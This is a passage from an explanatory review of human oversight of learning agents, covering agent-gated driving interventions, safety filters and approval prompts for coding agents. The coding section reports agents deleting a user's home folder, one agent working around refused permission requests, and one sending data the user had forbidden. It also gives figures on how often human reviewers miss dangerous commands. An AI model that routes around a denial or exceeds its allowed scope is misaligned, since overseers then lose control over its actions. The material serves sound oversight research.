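In agent-gated methods, which some researchers call robot-gated, the system decides when it needs a person. For example, some driverless taxis call a remote worker for help. The person can do other things between requests, but the trigger must detect danger. The miss rate in HACO's theorem is then the trigger's miss rate, and even an attentive person cannot lower it unless they are also watching.

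The simplest trigger is uncertainty. The designers train several versions of the policy, and the system asks for help when the versions' proposed actions differ by more than a set amount. The system can miss a real need for help or ask unnecessarily, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each from a driving simulator. When the car ahead suddenly turned right, the supervisor saw a need to intervene, but the versions agreed closely enough that the system did not ask. Later, it asked for help while a more experienced agent was handling a curve well. Versions trained on the same data can share a mistake, and they may agree in a dangerous place because the agent has been there a few times. Some methods add an estimate of risk and aim for a chosen rate of requests. This limits the person's workload, but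 a rate that suits a quiet road may be too low in a storm.

Another trigger predicts failure by learning when people intervened in the past, so it copies their habits. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan (2025) give an example in which such a trigger was likely to request help although the car was driving safely. They suspect the trigger had learned this from people who were overcautious near hazards. If those people had instead reacted late, the trigger would presumably have learned to request help late.

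Cai and colleagues instead use a learned value to decide when the agent should request help. After a period of ordinary human supervision, they train a network to output −1 for the actions people took and +1 for agent actions that differ from the person's by more than a set amount. The training also passes part of each value back to earlier steps, so the agent can request help before a mistake happens. It does so when the value for its next action exceeds a threshold. As the agent comes to act like the person, the values fall and the requests become rarer without anyone adjusting the threshold. Compared with a trigger based on uncertainty and risk, this reduced the human effort spent on takeovers and improved learning efficiency by about 40 per cent.

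This value measures disagreement with a person, which only approximates danger. An agent that passes a cone safely on the left will seem to need help if the person always passes on the right, and the agent won't request help with a mistake that the person also tends to make. *Q-OIL* found that trained policies in robot manipulation often did the task differently from the people who corrected them.

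Designers can combine a learned trigger with a watching person, as Lin and colleagues did. If the trigger misses one danger in ten and the person misses one in ten of those, one in a hundred gets past both. This assumes the misses are independent, but fog or low sun could make both miss the same danger. The combination also means someone has to watch again. And a well-timed request achieves little if the person gives the wrong answer, as when Yan's participants approved almost half the overreach that automated review had referred to them.

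### Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy

Xue and colleagues designed their method, AGSA, for people who watch inattentively and drive badly. A separate gating agent decides at each step whether to call for help. It estimates the long-term value of asking and of not asking, and asks if the first is higher. When it does, the person has three jobs:

1. They say whether the situation really warranted a request.
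2. They control the vehicle for a fixed number of steps, which was four in the experiments.
3. They say whether this takeover went better than their previous one, worse, or about the same.

The answer to the third question trains a model that gives every action a score. If R is the total score of the new takeover and R′ that of the previous one, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers the new one is

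P(new is better) = e^R / (e^R + e^R′)

Equal totals give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the person's answers. The gating agent's reward then combines the two kinds of judgement:

reward for the gating agent = (1 if the request was warranted, otherwise 0) + 0.03 × predicted score of what follows

It therefore learns to ask when people agree that help was needed and when asking leads to better driving.

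The driving agent learns from a much simpler signal, a reward of −1 for the action just before a request and 0 for every other action. The usual reinforcement learning methods spread this penalty to earlier steps. The agent never imitates the person's driving, which serves only to get the car out of trouble, so a clumsy takeover does limited damage to what the agent learns. A needless request does more damage because it penalizes an action that may have been fine.

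### A guarantee that depends on good judgement

Xue and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the person and agent perform together. Write J for the expected discounted total of true rewards, and δ for the largest error that the learned score makes for any action in any state. Then

J(pair) ≥ the higher of J(person) and J(agent) − 2δ / (1 − γ)²

The gating agent compares two estimates, each of which can be wrong by up to δ / (1 − γ) once errors at later steps are included. Choosing the wrong option therefore loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ) at any one step, and adding up these losses over the whole drive multiplies the limit by another 1 / (1 − γ). A matching limit applies to safety costs, and a driving agent trained to the optimum on the −1 penalties does at most 4δ / (1 − γ)² worse than the person.

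If δ were zero, the pair would do at least as well as the better of the two, however badly the other one drove. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the formula multiplies δ by 20,000. If true rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, the highest possible total is 100, so the guarantee becomes empty once δ reaches 0.005. HACO's theorem requires a person who almost never makes a driving mistake, while AGSA's requires a score that is almost perfect everywhere.

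Xue and colleagues assume that people's judgements are accurate, because it is easier to say which of two drives was better than to drive well. This is reasonable, but if a step takes a tenth of a second, as in the HACO experiment, each takeover lasts less than half a second, which gives people little to compare. Even perfect comparisons would cover only the person's own driving, while δ is the worst error for any action, including those that only the agent would try. The researchers found that the learned score did not generalise well to the agent's actions. When they used it to train the agent directly in place of the −1 penalties, average performance on a simulated hopping robot fell from 94 to −3, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The drop was much smaller for two other robots.

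The theorem also leaves out the judgement of whether a request was warranted, although the real gating agent uses it. Tests on simulated robots, with programs of varying skill in place of people, suggest that both this judgement and the comparison between takeovers help, and that the comparison usually matters more. AGSA produced good walking even when the program in the human role walked badly, but the judgements came from the simulator's true rewards or from an expert policy's estimates. This shows that the method works when control is poor but judgement is good. It is unknown how quickly its performance deteriorates as the judgements get worse.

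### Students new to the simulator

The test with real people used college students who were familiar with keyboard controls but knew little or nothing about the driving simulator. Xue and colleagues do not report how many took part, whether they could drive, or whether they had studied machine learning, so "non-expert" here means only that they were new to this simulator. Random delays and speed changes made mistakes more likely. Each method had three training runs of 20,000 steps, and the trained agents then drove alone on new maps. A violation is a collision or a departure from the road.

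| How the system decided | Steps that needed the person | Violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGSA's gating agent | 40% | 51 | 5.8 | 40% |
| Uncertainty | 87% | 55 | 8.4 | 0% |
| Predicted failure | 47% | 66 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Estimated chance of reaching the goal | 65% | 74 | 5.0 | 6% |
| Person watched throughout (PVP) | 100% | 64 | 6.1 | 17% |
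| Person watched throughout (RLIF) | 100% | 63 | 3.9 | 19% |

AGSA had about a fifth fewer violations in training than the two methods in which students watched the whole time, so for people new to a task, responding to requests may be safer than constant watching. The gating agent can't be credited with the whole difference, because the methods also train the driving agent differently. AGSA had only four fewer violations than the uncertainty trigger, a difference too small to be sure of with three runs.

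The finished agents were not safe. AGSA's agent succeeded most often but still had almost six violations per drive, more than three of the other five agents had. This is partly because it got further. An agent that soon gets stuck has less opportunity to hit anything, which probably explains why the predicted-failure method's agent had the fewest violations and no successes. Relative to the driving score, which is higher for agents that make more progress, AGSA and RLIF had about the same number of violations.

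The students clearly preferred being asked over watching constantly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for the two constant-watching methods. They rated their stress at 2.0, compared with 3.5 and 4.3. Xue and colleagues think the students were more relaxed partly because they weren't directly responsible for violations. But this also means nobody is responsible for noticing what the gating agent misses.

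### What carries over to a finished agent

HACO and AGSA involve a person during training, but their finished agents drive alone. Steering a trained agent is different because a person stays involved after training.

HACO's theorem applies to this case too, because its proof does not depend on the agent learning. It covers any agent whose actions a person can replace, as long as the two error rates hold. AGSA's guarantee for the pair would also cover a frozen agent if the gating agent stayed on, but Xue and colleagues did not test this.

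High-level commands reduce people's opportunities to act unsafely far more than their opportunities to miss a danger, since danger can arise at any step. In the driving test of Policy Dissection, people pressed a key on only 2.6 steps per drive. If each press had a 1 per cent chance of causing a crash, the presses would cause at most about 2.6 crashes in 100 drives. Someone controlling the car throughout, with the same chance of error at every step, would crash on most drives. But a bad command does more harm than a single bad movement, since it can govern many steps before anyone corrects it.

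For a frozen agent, the risk from misses at each step is roughly

chance that the agent proposes something unsafe × chance that the person misses it

If a better agent cuts the first figure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, but the long quiet periods raise the miss rate from 5 to 50 per cent, the product stays at 0.05 per cent and safety does not improve. Neither HACO nor AGSA measured how the miss rate changes as an agent gets better. HACO's training lasted only about 50 minutes, and AGSA's experiments lasted no more than 30.

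Designers who want an agent to be safe without a supervisor can aim for a different kind of guarantee. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, train an agent alongside an automatic backup policy. The backup takes over when the agent's proposed action would raise the estimated chance of failure too far above that of the backup's own action. From the agent's point of view, the attempt ends there with a reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished agent, running without the backup, satisfies

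risk of the finished agent ≤ risk of the backup + learning shortfall

The shortfall is the amount by which the agent misses the best possible result in training. If the backup has a 1 per cent risk of failure and the shortfall is 0.02, the finished agent's risk is at most 3 per cent. The agent performs less well if the best way of doing the task passes through situations where the backup would have intervened. A person could replace the backup program only if they intervened as consistently as it does, which is difficult for people who are tired or inexperienced.

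Some robots keep learning from human takeovers after release. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one group of methods retrains the whole policy on the person's corrections, while another leaves the policy fixed and trains a small correction on top. In both cases, a mistaken takeover can affect what the robot does later, when the person who took over may no longer be there to notice.

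## Safety filters that correct unsafe commands

Supervisors will sometimes miss danger, so a safety filter checks every command before it takes effect, whoever gave it. The filter changes commands that would lead to failure and lets the rest through untouched. With a perfect filter, a beginner could press a car's accelerator at any moment without crashing.

Checking a command is hard because the harm may come much later. An action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A filter therefore needs a way to calculate which outcomes are still possible after a command.

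### The safe set

Engineers first define a failure set of all the states that count as failures, such as a car touching a wall. They describe it with a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative inside the set.

An agent with a positive margin now may still be unable to avoid failure later. The safe set contains only states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. Engineers find this set using a safety value function, V(s), which is the smallest margin the agent will ever reach from state s if it does everything it can to avoid failure. If V(s) is zero or more, s is in the safe set.

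In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards add up, so a thousand good seconds can outweigh a crash. V depends only on the worst moment, which comes either now or later. This gives the safety Bellman equation, in which s′ is the state that follows action a:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a stop line and moving at 15 metres per second. Once a second, the driver can brake (losing 5 m/s), hold the speed or accelerate (gaining 5 m/s), and the car then travels for a second at the new speed. Crossing the line is a failure, so the margin is the distance left to the line. A car braking from 15 m/s covers 10 metres in the first second, 5 in the next and none in the third, so it needs 15 metres to stop. The same calculation gives 5 metres from 10 m/s and 30 metres from 20 m/s.

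| Action | New speed | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | V(s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10 m/s | 30 m | 5 m | 25 |
| Hold | 15 m/s | 25 m | 15 m | 10 |
| Accelerate | 20 m/s | 20 m | 30 m | −10 |

The value of the starting state is min{40, max(25, 10, −10)} = 25. Accelerating leaves the car 20 metres short of the line, so a check covering only the next second would allow it. But the car would then overshoot the line by 10 metres whatever the driver did next.

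### Late takeovers and early corrections

A last-resort filter lets the person do anything that keeps the value at zero or above. When a command would make the value negative, the filter switches to a fallback, which in this example is full braking.

A control barrier function also limits how fast the value may shrink. In one common form, an action is allowed only if

V(s′) ≥ (1 − α) × V(s)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the value that one step may use up. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to the person's command. If α is 0.5, the value in the example may fall from 25 to no less than 12.5. Holding the speed would take it to 10, so the filter brakes slightly.

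The next table follows a driver who never brakes. The barrier filter can brake at any strength up to 5 m/s per second.

| Second | Speed removed by last-resort filter | Speed removed by barrier filter (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 2 | 5 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| 3 | 0 m/s | 3.4 m/s |
| 4 | 5 m/s | 3.4 m/s |
| 5 | 5 m/s | 3.9 m/s |

Both filters keep the car behind the line. The last-resort filter brakes at full strength, releases the brakes, and then brakes hard twice more, while the barrier filter slows the car gradually. The barrier filter gives a smoother ride, but it also corrects a driver who was about to brake anyway. A smaller α makes the corrections earlier and more frequent.

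### Eighty-three people in a racing simulator

The stopping distance of a racing car sliding through a bend is harder to work out than those above. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) introduces a barrier filter that needs no equations for the car's motion. *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track* (d'Oleire Uquillas) describes how the filter works and what happened when people drove with it.

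The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The training software treated the simulator as a black box, trying actions and recording how close the car came to leaving the track or hitting something. The network learned Q(s, a), the safety value of taking action a in state s and then doing everything possible to stay safe. V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. Because Q scores each action directly, the filter can compare the driver's steering and pedal inputs with nearby alternatives without predicting where each would take the car. It then chooses the closest alternative that doesn't reduce the safety value too fast.

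In the study, 83 people each drove in the simulator with either no filter, a last-resort filter or the new filter. Compared with no filter, the new one cut failures to close to zero and increased satisfaction, without reducing people's sense of control or comfort. It was at least as robust as the last-resort filter, and the people using it felt more in control and were more satisfied than those using the last-resort filter. Their driving was also smoother, with less jerk (sudden change in acceleration).

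This is good evidence that a filter can prevent most failures without making people feel that the car has taken over. d'Oleire Uquillas gives no exact failure rates and doesn't split the results by driving skill, so the results don't show whether the weakest drivers ended up as safe as the strongest. The filter also learned in the same simulator where people tested it, and a real car on worn tyres would behave differently from the simulated one.

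### Real vehicles and real users

Filters have also worked on full-size cars. Voros, Li and colleagues (2025) had a driver on a test track try to steer out of the lane, and their filter intervened just enough to prevent it. Inside the lane, the driver's steering passed through unchanged. The filter relies on separate software to judge the driver's intent, which matters when someone leaves the lane on purpose to avoid a cyclist.

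Deliberate mistakes test a filter clearly, whereas ordinary use may contain too few mistakes to show its benefit. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) reports an experiment in which people steered a legged robot around obstacles with and without a barrier-based controller. The controller reduced their effort without bringing the robot closer to obstacles, but there was no statistically significant gain in safety. The researchers couldn't make their volunteers steer badly, so they examined that case in simulation. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people who operated a robot arm remotely rated barrier-based help above two other kinds of assistance for control, support and safety, although a feeling of safety is weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

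Some people cannot use a powered wheelchair without such protection. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, by Loke, Goh and colleagues, starts from LUCI, a commercial accessory that detects obstacles and drop-offs and limits the chair's speed towards them. LUCI divides the chair's surroundings into eight zones and updates each zone's speed limits ten times a second. But if someone drives at a door frame, slowing down may leave them stuck in front of it.

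The researchers added REACT, which takes over when LUCI has to cut the command heavily. It scores 21 headings within 60 degrees either side of the user's for safety and for closeness to what the user asked for. It gives more weight to safety, so it can turn the chair sharply. REACT responds to the current surroundings and has no value function, so the argument about safe sets doesn't apply to it directly.

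Four wheelchair users with different impairments tried the system over five sessions, using controls such as a joystick, switches in the headrest or a tube that responds to breathing. They liked it, and their control inputs improved in many situations, but the effects varied widely by person, control device and task. Users can override LUCI with one button, which also turns REACT off. They may need to do this to get close to a table, but they must then keep themselves safe.

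### A copilot that waits until every goal agrees

Before the racing study, some of the same interest in preserving people's control had led to a different rule. In 2024, McMahan, Peng and colleagues, in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, presented interventional diffusion assistance, in which a trained copilot replaces a person's action only if its own is better for every goal the person might have. If g is a goal and Q is now the expected total reward rather than a safety margin, the copilot steps in when

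Q(copilot's action, g) > Q(person's action, g) for every g

A person trying to land a spacecraft on the left pad can therefore steer left even if the copilot would have gone right. If the craft is about to flip over, levelling it is better whichever pad the person is aiming for, so the copilot intervenes.

Eight people with no prior experience tested this in Lunar Lander, a simple game with nine possible landing zones. Each played 90 rounds alone, 90 with a copilot that adjusted every action, and 90 with the new rule, without being told which was active.

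| | Landed in the right zone | Crashed or flew out of bounds | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Copilot steps in by the rule | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The rule gave by far the most successful landings, and people felt more in control than with the constant copilot. But the constant copilot had a lower crash rate, 3.6 per cent compared with 8.2 per cent for the rule. It often kept the craft hovering until time ran out, which avoided a crash but didn't achieve a landing. Eight people are too few to establish how large the difference in crash rates is.

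McMahan and colleagues prove two limits on performance. Let J be the expected discounted reward, β the weighted share of control that the copilot takes, R the range of the reward for one step and D the average difference between the person's and the copilot's choices. Then

J(pair) ≥ J(person) − β × R × D × (γ / (1 − γ))²

J(pair) ≥ J(copilot) − (1 − β) × R × D × (γ / (1 − γ))²

If the person is near-perfect, the copilot almost never steps in, so β is close to 0 and the pair does at least as well as the person. If the person is very poor, β is close to 1 and the pair does at least as well as the copilot. Between these extremes the limits are very loose. If γ is 0.99, the last factor is 9,801, while total rewards can differ by at most 100 × R. If D is 1, the first limit rules nothing out once β passes about 1 per cent, and the second rules nothing out until β reaches about 99 per cent.

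The proof of the second limit also has a gap. It assumes that when the copilot stays out, the person's action is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal, but the rule guarantees this only for at least one goal. For example, someone who wants the right-hand pad but drifts left by mistake gets no help, because drifting left would suit the left-hand pad. Neither limit directly restricts crashes, since both compare the pair with a person or a copilot who may crash too.

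### When safety stops depending on the person

A safety filter can offer a stronger guarantee, and the reasoning is short. From any state in the safe set, at least one action leads to another state in the safe set. The filter always chooses such an action, so the agent never leaves. This makes no assumption about the person's commands, unlike HACO's theorem, where human errors set the limit on risk. It does require four things:

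- Engineers can write the failure as a margin that the system can measure.
- A safe fallback exists, and the system can carry it out.
- The agent is inside the safe set when the filter starts.
- The value function is accurate.

The braking car shows how the last three can fail. If the filter switches on when the car is 20 metres from the line and moving at 20 m/s, it can only reduce the overshoot. Something similar happens when a child runs into the road, because the failure set moves and the car may suddenly be outside the safe set.

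If the road is icy and the brakes remove only 2.5 m/s per second, stopping from 15 m/s takes 37.5 metres instead of 15. A filter designed for a dry road would still let the driver hold that speed for the first second, leaving 25 metres to the line. The car would then overshoot the line by 12.5 metres, even though the filter had followed its rule.

Learned value functions add errors of their own. The safety Bellman equation doesn't suit standard reinforcement learning methods, which need a discount factor to settle on an answer. Training therefore uses a modified version:

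V(s) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(s) + γ × min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }

This mixes some of the current margin into the value, which makes it too optimistic. A car 28 metres from the line at 20 m/s needs 30 metres to stop, so its true value is −2. With γ at 0.9, the modified equation gives +2.8, so the filter would treat the car as safe. With γ at 0.99, it gives −1.5, which is still too high but has the right sign.

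A neural network also gives only an approximate answer. Designers can allow for errors by accepting only actions whose estimated value exceeds a buffer. If the estimates are never wrong by more than the buffer and the fallback is itself reliable, as full braking is on a dry road, the guarantee still holds. But the error has to stay that small in every state the person might reach, and nobody can check all of those states for a racing car. Beginners are more likely than experts to reach states that were rare in training, such as sliding backwards through a bend. A learned filter may therefore be least accurate for the people who need it most, which would make safety depend partly on the user's skill again.

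### Filters that take rules in words

Most filters prevent only the failures that engineers defined in advance, but a household would want to set its own rules, such as "avoid the wine bottle". Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter for a simulated robot arm. The filter takes a rule like this as input, along with the camera images. They tested it in 50 scenes per task, with a controller that did not account for the rule.

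| | No filter | Filter given exact object positions | Filter using camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: drives with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block: task success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table: drives with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |

Collisions fell but stayed common, and the robot got much less done. The filter did respond to the words in a separate test of the block task, where the arm touched a permitted object in 74 per cent of attempts and a forbidden one in 26 per cent. With objects new to the filter, the arm touched the forbidden one 52 per cent of the time. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys the rule.

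During training, the researchers could measure failure as a distance because the simulator tracked the position of every object. Spilling a drink, toppling a stack or putting something heavy on something fragile can't be measured that way, so they tested whether eleven vision-language models could recognise such failures from images. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly passed 95.2 per cent of the harmless scenes but detected only 56.4 per cent of the failures. A filter trained on its labels would treat many failures as safe.

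For mobile robots, *From Words to Safety* (Tabbara and colleagues, 2025) separates interpreting an instruction from enforcing it. A language model translates the instruction into a structured rule, a vision system finds the objects it mentions, and a conventional filter enforces the rule. Enforcement therefore no longer has to come from a network that learned what "avoid" means. However, the filter would enforce a mistranslated rule just as strictly as a correct one.

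Barriers can also keep one person's preference from overriding something more important. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, steer a frozen policy with two costs in a fixed order. The first, g, covers what the robot can physically do, such as not climbing a kerb. The second, f, covers a preference, such as keeping off the lawn. Each time the policy refines its planned route, the software moves the route against the direction

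∇f + λ∇g

where ∇f and ∇g point towards higher costs. If following the preference already lowers g enough, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is just large enough to meet the requirement on g. Adding the two costs with fixed weights would not ensure this, since a long enough stretch of lawn could eventually outweigh the kerb. In one delivery example, the distance on grass fell from 28.3 metres to zero. The protection holds only "to first order", meaning for very small changes to the route, so a larger change could still make g worse.

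### Carts, advice and wrong emails

*Human-AI Safety* proposed applying filters to conversation as well. If an assistant is about to tell someone to heat food in a bowl, the filter would change the sentence to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built filters of this kind for agents that read and write text. They define failure by what happens in the world and not by the wording. For a shopping agent, the margin is

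ℓ = budget − cart total

In a shopping test, the agent had a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout, so removing cheap items first could make it impossible to meet the budget. The filter, based on a small language model, met the budget for seven of eight starting carts. The same model without the safety training succeeded on five, and the much larger GPT-4o on seven.

The researchers also trained a filter for a simulated car that an AI agent steers from a written description of its surroundings. Most filters for language models refuse when they detect danger, but refusing to steer a moving car can cause a crash. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained the danger detector together with a fallback that takes over the steering. When the fallback drove the whole way, it failed on 18.8 per cent of drives, compared with 59.4 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and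 13.2 per cent for a filter that was given the car's exact position. The filter was also overconfident, as it flagged only 56 per cent of the actions from which its fallback could not have recovered.

A third version gave advice to a driver played by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so the filter only had to determine when to give advice and how to word it. The failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver that listened only to urgent advice, it fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. A filter that can only advise cannot guarantee safety, because the person may ignore it.

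These examples work because a simulator can report a collision or a total. Pandya and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation, along with each filter's single, fixed definition of failure. The framework is poorly suited to preventing wrong emails, because whether an email is wrong depends on what the sender meant, who receives it and what they already know. No sensor measures how close a draft is to being a mistake. There is also no gradual approach to failure for a barrier to slow, because the draft is harmless until the agent sends it, and sending it cannot be undone.

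Holding each email for a few minutes before sending it would restore a fallback, much as the shopping agent could still change the cart before checkout. A person or an automated review of the agent's actions would still have to judge whether the email was wrong.

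## Approving the plans and actions of software agents

The usual way to prevent an agent from sending a wrong email is to make it ask the user first. Many software agents ask for approval before they act, and some also ask earlier, by showing the user a plan. Most of the evidence on how well people judge these requests comes from programmers, who let agents edit files and run commands on their computers.

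### Two places to ask

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, such as a request to read a file, and a program called the harness carries out the call and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes its next call. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Some tools do one fixed job, but the shell tool runs any command the user could type, so one line of text can build a program or erase a disk.

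Through the harness, a user can review an agent's whole plan or its individual actions. Suppose a developer wants a bookmark manager to keep deleted bookmarks in a bin. In plan mode, the agent reads the code without changing it, then proposes a plan that covers which files it will edit and whether searches will skip the bin. The developer can accept the plan, ask for changes or reject it. An approved plan serves as a high-level command. With action prompts, the developer gives per-step feedback by allowing or denying each risky tool call, which the harness shows just before running it.

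### Why users reject more plans than actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97 per cent of action prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve action prompts by reflex and examine plans more carefully.

The 97 per cent figure is weak evidence of this by itself. Most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, that reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

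The gap between plans and actions has other possible explanations. A plan contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough to reject it. If people objected to each decision 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would reject 39 per cent of plans that contained 16 decisions. People may also routinely reject plans to ask for better ones, since little work is wasted before the agent has started. They probably also use plan mode for the tasks that worry them. The ten software practitioners whom Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed for *WAYPOINT* put more planning into large, unfamiliar or sensitive changes. Anthropic doesn't say what counts as a rejection or why users rejected plans, so readers can't tell from its figures which of these explanations are right.

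Approving plans can become a habit as well. Felder and colleagues cite a deployment of another coding system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82 per cent of plans. Six of the ten practitioners skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. One of them spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

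### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice danger. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

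The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated reviewer, a language model that checks each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

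The testers would also have added little as a second check. They blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would still have let 110 through. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

These results don't show how well laypeople would do. The participants were professional testers, and Anthropic doesn't describe their programming experience. Someone who has never used a shell might approve everything, or might refuse anything unfamiliar. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked safe commands. It published the results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default for individual and team subscribers. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to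 explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6 per cent may be a poor estimate of what users catch in their own projects.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It covers sessions that the company's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automated review. Users chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions under automated review, that would lower the share with serious harm even if users were no safer.

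### Prompts that show commands instead of consequences

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, the harness ran actions without prompting the user, typically because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. People who post about lost files are not a random sample, so the reports can be used to study how approval fails but not to estimate how often it does.

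Prompts usually show the command and leave the user to work out its effect. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent, Codex, to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a script that checked for the file, made the replacement and searched for the old and new words. It also included an option to turn off prompts for that kind of edit. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. The routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" stands for that folder in the shell.

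Many users respond by switching the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of active command-line users have written standing rules that allow some shell commands, and many of these rules are broad enough to let almost anything run.

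In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said they read agents' requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

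Still, 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which is sensible but fails when a dangerous request looks routine. The figure is also self-reported, so it probably overstates how careful people are. Salerno and colleagues warn that software which learns from past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of what people want.

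The scope of a denial can also be unclear. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits. Someone who refuses access to a password file may want to protect only that file, or may not want the agent to use the password at all.

### Better prompts and later decisions

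If the main problem is missing information, better prompts should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They don't report the volunteers' technical background. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

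Each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe requests with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

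Volunteers clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave more information. It is less certain that stating the consequence helped, since the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took about 17 seconds longer per decision than with the short description, which would add 14 minutes over 50 prompts. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, someone might see hundreds of safe requests before a dangerous one.

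Zhong and colleagues instead let the agent act first and have the user review its changes later. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did, so the agent can undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed separate, so a user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer decisions from the user, and the agents succeeded just as often. This works only for changes that can be held until the user reviews them. YoloFS can't undo the agent's reading of a password, so it still asks the user before opening sensitive files, and it can't take back a sent email.

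### When people edit plans

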